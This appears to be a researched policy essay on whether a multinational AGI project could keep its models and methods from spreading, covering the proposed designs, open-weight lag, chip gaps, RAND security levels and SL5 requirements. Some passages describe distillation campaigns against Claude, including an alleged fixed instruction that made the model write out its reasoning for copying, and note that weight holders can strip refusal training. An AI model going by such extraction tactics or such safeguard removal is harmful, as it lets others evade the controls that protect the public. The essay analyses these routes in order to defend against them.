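# Can a multilateral project to develop advanced AI keep its technology from spreading?

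## The proposed projects and the objection that their technology would spread

In a multilateral project to develop advanced AI, several governments would sponsor and oversee the work together. Today private companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable systems. Since about 2019, academics and policy researchers have suggested that governments do this jointly instead. They argue that the work is becoming too expensive for most countries to do alone, that sole control of such systems would give one state or company dangerous power, and that rivals racing to build them neglect safety.

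Critics reply that the technology would not stay inside the project. They fear diffusion, the spread of a technology to new holders by any route, lawful or not. Some of it would be leakage, which is unauthorised spread through theft, carelessness or departing staff. Some would come from defection, where a member government uses the technology in breach of the agreed rules, either inside the project or after leaving it.

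### How developers make an advanced model

A current AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random values and run text, images and other data through the model. A program measures how wrong the model's predictions are, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Developers then train the model to follow instructions, work through problems and operate software. The result is a file of trained weights, and anyone who has that file and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

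Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and the calculation they perform. The calculation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4, released by the American company OpenAI in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, while the cost of the cluster of chips behind it will rise from $3 billion to about $21 billion. The paper warns that the method behind these projections is rough.

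To build a frontier model, one at or near the current state of the art, developers need methods and tacit knowledge as well as chips and data. The methods are the algorithms, training recipes and data techniques that produce a model or its successor. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading companies mostly keep these as trade secrets because patents would reveal them. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people gain from experience and that documents do not fully convey, such as a sense of why a training run has gone wrong.

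Most of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but their definitions of it differ. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), concedes that the term has no agreed definition and cites OpenAI's, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The philosopher William MacAskill uses a more demanding definition in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that humans can do, and more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Abecassis and colleagues mostly avoid the term and write about frontier models. The definition matters to the objection because a thief would gain far less from a good present-day model than from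 a system able to do nearly all human work, including AI research.

### Who would join, who would hold the technology, and who could build elsewhere

MAGIC has the widest membership of the main designs. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that powerful states such as the United States and China would champion it, and that every other country could sign the treaty. They admit that including more countries may weaken security, so they propose that many countries accept the treaty's restrictions while only a few people do the research.

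Other writers propose a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory whose members share accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Belfield distinguishes four things the label can mean: a general AI research centre, a centre for socially useful applications, a centre for AI safety, and a project that trains frontier models. He thinks CERN is a poor comparison for a frontier project, because geopolitical adversaries can work together on physics that has little military use, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset and the risk of espionage is very high. He therefore rules out a joint project with China and proposes a partnership of the US government, leading Western companies and democratic allies, including the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some EU states.

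MacAskill's design, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after the international organisation that built a global satellite communications system, would begin with nine founding members. These are the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries the semiconductor industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make China more likely to participate. China and Taiwan could both join later, as could large companies.

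Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership that excludes the United States and China. It is for what they call bridge powers, countries that have real strength in AI research, data and computing but lack the scale to keep up at the frontier alone. By their figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Bridge powers are better placed in talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership is meant to spare its members a choice between depending on foreign models and slowly declining without them.

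The designs also differ in how much access members would have to the technology. MAGIC would keep it in a single facility in a neutral place, cut off from the internet, with staff in separate compartments. Hausenloy and colleagues would have the consortium vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from signatory countries. Members would receive scientific results first and economic gains later, but not the models. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, guarded by its national security agencies. The United States would make the decisions, and its allies could object or leave.

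MacAskill's Forethought design gives the allies more. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would set aside 10% for all countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages to later members, including companies, which would get no vote. The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The nine founders together would hold 67%, just over the required share of the votes. A private company would do the development under contract, and half the computing capacity would be outside the United States. The founders would share custody of the encrypted weights and hold switches that can shut down the data centres.

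The bridge powers would spread their technology furthest. Abecassis and colleagues envisage a few core facilities, with members regularly sharing research findings and the founders choosing whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. They also observe that members with different strategic interests would find it hard to maintain a blanket policy of withholding the technology. They list this as an additional benefit, though a critic could cite it as evidence for the objection.

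Under MAGIC, signatories would outlaw all training runs outside the project above a set amount of compute, order cloud providers to block them, and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out or cheated. Members of MacAskill's project would also halt frontier training outside it, but his draft treaty would let a member train a model above 10^27 FLOP, fifty times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, with the project's approval and under oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respect the same limit would receive access to some models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members will not use AI against their sovereignty. Forethought would exclude countries that do not respect the limit from all AI-related trade.

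Belfield's proposal starts without a ban. If a pilot went well, the remaining private and national projects could merge into the partnership, and chip makers could sell to it first and perhaps, for a time, only to it. The bridge powers would restrict no one and would compete with American and Chinese developers who are ahead of them.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have committed to building a frontier model on the way to AGI. The closest effort is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December. The French presidency presented it as a public-private venture in sovereign AI research (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026).

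According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and divide computing time among their projects. The French presidency values the first phase's resources at more than €1 billion, and puts the private partners' initial pledge at €800 million over five years, some of it in computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 graphics processors running continuously. Jupiter, a German public supercomputer, has 24,000, slightly more than twice as many.

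EFAI is an early, exploratory form of joint development. Its founders want it to work on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation, which are too far from commercial use for many investors. They say they support open science but have not settled the terms on which the laboratory would publish its models or weights. It should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) describes the same launch as a collaboration to foster new European start-ups, and reports separate corporate pledges to build computing capacity for advanced models. Neither EFAI nor these pledges amount to the projects that Belfield or MacAskill describe.

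Most other diplomacy concerns oversight. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed a declaration with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). The United States and China have discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

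The accord in that headline, the San Francisco Declaration, is more relevant to containment. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which these announcements use as another name for AI.) The United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Five of the ten signatories are also on MacAskill's list of founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The signatories agreed to protect supply chains, but they did not agree to build anything together.

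Governments and laboratories have also agreed to share science. In October, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which promises researchers wider access to AI tools, data and computing (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). CERN announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral AI the same month. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes the planned product as a model trained on simulated particle collisions, so the partnership is not a "CERN for AI" in the sense of a project to develop frontier AI.

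### The objection

A reader put the objection plainly in an online discussion of a report that recommended Intelsat as a model. Preventing diffusion from a multilateral project would be hard, if not impossible, the reader told the report's authors, and this could be enough to defeat the case for such a project even if several other strong arguments favoured it. The reader offered this as an intuition. As an argument it needs three premises:

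1. A multilateral project cannot contain its technology.
2. The resulting spread would do grave harm.
3. That harm outweighs every other merit of the project.

If all three hold, governments should reject the project. But each can be read in a stronger or a weaker way, and the argument can seem better than it is if its defender switches between the two readings. Containment means keeping a technology from unauthorised holders for a stated time, and it is a matter of degree. Something will almost certainly leak from a large international organisation eventually, but that proves little. The critic must show that outsiders would obtain the weights or the crucial methods early enough, and in complete enough form, to matter. Whether grave harm follows then depends on who obtains them and what chips they have. The last premise requires comparing the project with the alternative, because if governments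 reject it, somebody else will probably build the technology and will also have secrets that could leak.

Theft would harm some designs more than others. MAGIC depends almost entirely on being the only developer, so one stolen copy of its best model would undermine its purpose. MacAskill also wants at least a short monopoly, to give the project time to slow down at dangerous moments. Both his design and Belfield's rely on being some time ahead of the nearest rival, and theft would shorten that lead. The bridge powers would start without a lead. If American or Chinese developers copied their work, the members would lose money and bargaining power, but the thieves might learn little that was new to them. A criminal group or a smaller state might gain much more from the theft.

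One of the Intelsat report's authors answered the reader with five points:

- Some diffusion might be good, because it would reduce the concentration of power, so preventing all of it is not clearly the right aim.
- A limited membership would help to keep the technology in.
- The project could demand strong information security from its contractors, and members could forbid frontier development without it and give their own developers government-level protection.
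- Intelsat shared all its technical information with its members, but an AGI project could share only part and, for example, give each founder just an encrypted portion of the weights.
- Countries inside the project would have less reason to develop frontier AI of their own and perhaps release it openly.

The first point is that spread is not always harmful, and the next three are that a project could limit it. The fifth, about incentives, is that excluding a country could also lead to spread, since that country may become a source of diffusion itself. All five are brief suggestions, with no estimate of how well any of them would work. MacAskill's plan includes several of the same measures, and its draft treaty sets a strict standard, under which a model counts as secure only if nobody could steal it even with a state-level cyberattack. MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights "if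 technically feasible", but doesn't otherwise explain how the project would meet that standard.

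## What can spread, and how quickly it does so without theft

Even if the project lost no secrets, rivals would eventually catch up through their own research. A leak does damage by letting them catch up sooner. How much sooner depends on what they obtain and how fast they were already progressing.

### Leakage, defection and independent rediscovery

Outsiders can acquire a technology without leakage or defection. The developer may publish or sell it, or a rival may hire people who know how it works. Rivals can also rediscover it through their own research. News of a success often helps them, because they then know which line of research is worth pursuing.

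Leakage, defection and independent development call for different remedies. Guards, vetting and encryption work against leakage, and inspections or penalties may deter defection. None of these measures slows down a competent foreign team that has enough chips and knows from the project's announcement what it has achieved.

Some cases fit more than one category. An engineer who changes employers can lawfully take her experience with her, but if she also takes files, that is leakage. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities, is harder to classify because a customer can do it in breach of the seller's terms without breaking into the seller's computers. Better protection for the weights would not stop it, so this section groups it with the routes that need no theft.

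Rivals advance in any case, so containment can only delay the technology's spread. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the time before outsiders match the best models as preparation time. Cyber defenders with access to those models can use it to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without the safeguards. On this view, it is useful for a project to keep its best model to itself for eight months, even if everyone has an equivalent in the ninth.

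### What a copier gains from each part

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes chips from data, algorithms and trained models. The last three are information, which any number of people can use at once and which is hard to hold back. Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep other people from using them, and inspectors can count them.

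Anyone who copies the weights gets all of the model's current abilities at once, and with more chips they can run more copies. AISI notes that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but that people who hold the weights can often undo this training easily. The weights don't include instructions for building a successor, though, so they lose value as the leading developers build better models.

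An index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many standard tests gives an idea of how quickly AI capabilities spread without theft. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. In the same week as GPT-5.5, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, a model that anyone can download, which scores just under 152. So if someone had stolen GPT-5 on the day it came out, a free model would have been at least as good on this measure eight and a half months later.

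Methods can spread through documents, code and conversation. To use them, the recipient needs chips, data and capable staff, and must then wait for a training run to finish. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats three months as a plausible length for such a run, even at a company that immediately understood a competitor's innovation. Methods probably stay useful for longer than weights do, since developers tend to build each model on the methods used for the last. But they're worth less to a recipient with few chips, because some innovations, including the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), save proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

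Tacit knowledge moves with people, and money alone may not produce it. Meta had plenty of chips and data but still struggled to reach the frontier, and Abecassis and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of leading researchers. A rival can hire such people, but the developers with the most compute tend to outbid the others. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what the Chinese developer DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

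Chips can't be copied like files, so a country that wants more must buy, smuggle, rent or manufacture them. Sastry and colleagues point out that a few companies dominate key steps in chip manufacturing, and that large training runs are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

Access to a model's outputs gives the least complete copy of it. A customer can collect millions of the model's answers, but must supply another model to train on them. The trained model is usually weaker than the original, and to keep up, the customer must collect new answers whenever the seller releases a better model.

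### A rival eight months behind

A simplified example shows how differently these thefts would work out. Suppose that a rival's best model today is as good as the one the project had eight months ago, and that:

- The project improves its models at a steady pace.
- The rival's own research moves at the same pace, so without theft it would stay eight months behind.
- The rival has enough chips both to run the project's best model and to train one like it.
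- With stolen methods, the rival needs three months to master the recipe and train a model as good as the project's was on the day of the theft. It then advances from that level at its usual pace.
- The rival steals only once, and does not use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

The rival's lag, in months, would then change as follows.

| What the rival obtains | On the day of the theft | 3 months later | 6 months later | 12 months later |
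|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Weights only | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Methods only | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Weights and methods | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A rival that steals only the weights catches up at once, then falls behind by a month every month because the stolen model never improves. After eight months, its own researchers have built an equally good model, and the theft no longer affects its lag. If it steals only the methods, it gains nothing for three months, then permanently cuts its lag by five months. If it steals both, it catches up at once and also keeps the five-month gain.

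The figures would change if the rival had fewer chips. Suppose it can move at only three-quarters of the project's pace and needs four months to train a model using the stolen methods. A year later, it would be eleven months behind whether it had stolen nothing or only the weights, but six months behind if it had stolen the methods. A rival with almost no chips for training would gain nothing from the methods until it obtained more.

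The final assumption is the most doubtful. A capable stolen model could write code and produce training data for its successor. If it could do most AI research, as MacAskill's definition of AGI requires, it could also help the thief work out the missing methods, and the result in the second row of the table would move closer to that in the fourth. A spy who delivered new weights every three months would have a similar effect, since the lag would never exceed three months.

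A pause by the project would also change the result, because a stolen model goes out of date only if the project keeps improving on it. If the project stopped for three months to make its systems safer, the stolen copy would stay level with the project's best model, and the rival would spend those months on its own research. A theft would therefore do the most damage to MacAskill's plan if it came just before the kind of slowdown he has in mind.

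### How far behind outsiders are now

Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, give a rough baseline for how quickly others can catch up without theft. Chinese companies make most of the best ones. American companies and agencies accuse several of them of copying the outputs of American models, which is different from stealing the weights.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months, or six under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher. By the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the day it appeared. Its score of just under 152 beats that of every model released before November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro,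 which scored 153.

Epoch's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months, but the gap varied widely. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a programming benchmark called WeirdML, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI then released a preview of o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Only four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of that kind, although it did not fully catch up.

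Epoch's method probably understates the gap. Developers can tune their models to do well on published tests, and Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held for Epoch's index, four months would become nearly eight. Epoch also can't score models without enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased.

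AISI tested only cyber abilities, using 70 short tasks and a smaller number of long simulated attacks. One of the attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the long attacks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it had fewer attacks to compare, and none of its simulated networks had active defenders.

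AISI also warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, two American models that had made unusually large advances in April. Later evidence suggests that matching them was harder. Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared in July and rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together and found it far behind those models at offensive cyber work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber abilities. So the same developers can be close behind on general tests but further behind on an ability that matters more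 to security agencies.

Benchmarks can also miss whether people find a model useful. R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success. If they're right, the gap in practical usefulness has narrowed more than the scores suggest.

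A project's nearest rival could be closer behind than open-weight models are. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a closed model that scores between 156 and 157 on Epoch's index. Companies with comparable talent and chips seem to match one another within weeks, so a project facing such a competitor should not count on even a four-month lead.

### How rivals catch up without stealing

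Secrecy about methods has not prevented quick rediscovery. A small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's release of o1, some with several times less compute. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first showed it was possible.

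Rediscovering the leaders' methods still takes work. MiniMax and Z.ai (known in China as Zhipu AI) use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If they could simply pick up those methods, most of the experiments would be unnecessary.

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time, so a rival can later match an old model with less. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 with less than a sixth of the compute that OpenAI had used 21 months earlier for GPT-4, and V3 scores seven points higher. The part of this improvement that comes from better methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress, is difficult to measure. V3's developers also had better data, some of which may have come from other companies' models. Since some methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, a rate of progress measured at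 the frontier may not apply to a rival with a small cluster.

Distillation is the most contested route. The basic technique is legitimate, and companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The American companies object to rivals distilling their models covertly and on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models.

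Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using Claude, and gave much larger numbers than before. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in fourteen days of July to DeepSeek. The operators linked to Alibaba allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and Alibaba allegedly used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen model. Moonshot allegedly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

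The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calling distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and saying that it significantly shortens their development time. Some of the details may be unreliable. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only at the end of September 2025, among the models it copied. China rejects the charges as unfounded and says that the whole industry uses the technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

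The number of exchanges is hard to translate into months. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects the figures from Anthropic's February and June disclosures and cautions that nobody has independently verified them. It also says that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not show that distillation was the cause, since Chinese engineers have also made real advances.

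Better evidence comes from distillations that researchers can inspect. In one case, smaller models from the Qwen family were trained on R1's outputs. R1 answered 80% of the questions on a mathematics competition test, while the largest distilled model answered 73% and the smallest 29%. Much of the ability therefore transferred, but far less of it to a very small model. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could make a rival's compute several times more effective. It would not replace all of the rival's own training, because a model typically also needs large-scale trial-and-error learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

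### Unequal holdings of chips

The leaders' advantage in compute is larger than that. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying helps companies with less compute, but Epoch doubts that it can make up for a tenfold difference, partly because the leaders can copy too. They read the same papers and can study open-weight models in detail.

The United States has almost five times as much compute as China, and US allies are much further behind. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the other six members of the G7 together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s (a chip widely used for AI) in October 2025, while the United States had about 1,079,000.

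Epoch suspects that the American lead over China has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has too, and thinks both could now grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, while export controls and a weaker chip industry hold China back. The leading companies can also use more copies of better models in their own research. This has had a modest effect so far, but Epoch expects the effect to grow in the next few years, and it could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. The longer-term outcome is less certain, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud, and China may eventually make enough good ones itself.

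A shortage of chips matters less each year for abilities that leading models already have. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A country denied large clusters may therefore be unable to lead but still able to get the abilities the leaders had a year earlier.

If methods leaked from a US-led project, few outsiders could make full use of them, and the largest danger would come from rivals that already had big clusters. The short lags of recent years are encouraging for a partnership of bridge powers, but any new method it found would be more useful to an American competitor with many times its compute.

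### Whether more secrecy would lengthen the lag

Publishing less than today's companies do would probably slow rivals only a little. The leading companies already keep most of their methods secret, and competitors still released models similar to o1 within months. Concealing that a new kind of model exists might slow rivals more, because they would not know what to try to build, but a project could hardly do that while selling the model or reporting its progress to several governments.

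Restricting access to outputs looks more promising. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) claims, on early evidence, that new defences have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. These defences mainly protect the transcripts of Claude's reasoning, which distillers value more than its final answers. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of harmless cases.

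These are a company's figures for its own product, and they measure the data taken rather than the time that rivals lose. Even a large cut might leave a rival enough data to distil a model. Epoch says that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were sufficient to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A 90% cut would leave 10 billion, more than twice what the R1 distillation required, while a 99% cut would leave 1 billion, which would be too little. The comparison is loose, since a rival copying a wider range of skills would need more data, but the difference between a 90% and a 99% cut could decide whether a rival has enough.

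Some distillers also buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Others settle for a weaker model. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Containment is meant to cause this kind of delay, but a project would benefit less from it if outside competitors were selling something just as good.

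Refusing customers is expensive. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A multilateral project would also risk pushing excluded countries into building their own models. Nobody has yet measured how much such restrictions affect the lag. They would probably delay a rival with few chips by some months, since distillation is its most useful shortcut, but would delay one with large clusters and experienced staff much less.

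## Theft by outside states and by insiders

Rivals can learn a good deal from published work, their own experiments and a model's outputs. Theft would give them more, and sooner, but a project also has more ways to prevent it. These protect model weights much better than they protect methods.

### Why weights are easier to guard than methods

Anyone who steals a model's weights has to move a very large file. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending it would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit a second, even if the thief used the whole connection. A developer can therefore slow a theft by keeping the weights on a few machines and limiting how much data those machines send out.

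Even a successful theft would help a rival less at that speed. In the earlier example, stolen weights let a rival eight months behind catch up on the day of the theft. If the weights took 93 days to arrive, the rival would receive a model that was already three months old.

The same restriction hardly affects methods. A training pipeline of 50,000 lines of code might fill two megabytes, which would take 16 seconds to send over a connection of 1 megabit per second. Many ideas are far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, draws on consultations with 20 experts. Some of them pointed out that an idea as important as the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The report finds no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to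 defend.

Methods also exist in more places, including the messages, slides and memories of everyone who has worked with them. The main defence is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know all of it, but strict compartments hinder researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop distillation. Epoch AI estimated that distilling DeepSeek's R1 would take about 4 billion tokens of text. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 16 gigabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection could carry in a day and a half. A project that let members or customers query its model would have to monitor the outputs they collected as well as protect the model's weights.

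Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, most of which also work for model weights. The experts thought that even an amateur could use several of them, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. They worried most about human sources, such as staff who take bribes, job applicants sent by a foreign intelligence service, and researchers who say too much at conferences. These judgements are about what is feasible and don't show how often such thefts happen.

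### RAND's security levels, and where developers stood in 2026

Most discussions of AI security use a scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each security level (SL) corresponds to an attacker with a certain number of people, amount of time and budget.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
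| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

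None of the levels means complete protection. SL4 means that a system can likely stop most attacks of the kind listed, and SL5 means only that someone could plausibly claim this. MacAskill's draft treaty sets a stricter standard than SL5, the highest level, because it counts a model as secure only if nobody could steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack.

The step from SL4 to SL5 matters because a multilateral project with the best AI in the world would very likely be a target of states' largest cyber operations. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 type a year, but that they reserve the largest ones for a handful of targets.

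In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached SL3. By spring 2026 the leading developers had broadly reached it and adopted a few SL4 measures, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026). Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run on certain systems and limited outgoing data, although it enforced that limit in the network and SL4 calls for enforcing it in hardware. This is one commentator's estimate, based partly on what the companies publish about themselves. If it is right, a determined state could probably still steal from any of them.

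Some attackers needed much less than a state's resources. The essay describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The month before, Anthropic had revealed information about the model early through a misconfigured website system and published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code by mistake. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The essay does not report a theft of weights in any of these incidents. The incidents fit the RAND experts' view that ordinary mistakes expose a great deal.

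### What SL5 would demand, and what it would cost

A non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI developers has begun to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would stay inside enclaves on this network that run only tested and signed code. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave each enclave, so that even if every other defence failed, sending the weights out over the network would take too long to be useful.

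The rooms would have shielding against stray radio signals and, where safety codes allowed, no windows. Staff would enter through a pair of interlocking doors and leave phones and other wireless devices outside. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and two people would have to authorise any critical operation on the weights.

Part of the equipment doesn't exist yet. The chips would have to encrypt the data passing between them, prevent their host computer from reading it, and resist physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks at all. Since such features take years to develop, the task force hopes only that by 2028 or 2029 developers will be able to put SL5 into effect within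 six months of deciding to.

Two of the requirements would be particularly awkward for a project spread across several countries. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another. Data exceeding the cap would have to be carried on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. MacAskill wants half the project's computing capacity outside the United States, so under these rules the project might have to train each model in one country and carry copies to the others.

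The other difficulty is protecting the finished model while customers use it. The draft covers training and internal use, but a project that sells access must connect its model to customers. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. According to the article, researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries. A project could keep its strongest model offline and sell a weaker one, but it would give up revenue and some of the benefits its members had joined for.

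In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. That figure covers whole facilities, so the extra cost of security would be lower. Abecassis and colleagues project that the chips for a single leading cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. This suggests that a group of rich governments able to afford the project could also afford to protect it.

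Slower research may be a bigger drawback than the expense, and it is much harder to estimate. To give methods the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would confine all sensitive work and conversation to approved sites, restrict travel, house some staff on the premises and bar anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. Their experts agreed that such measures would be expensive, but not on whether the benefits would justify them. Nevo is more optimistic about protecting weights. He told AI Frontiers that most of a laboratory's work doesn't require direct access to the full model's weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

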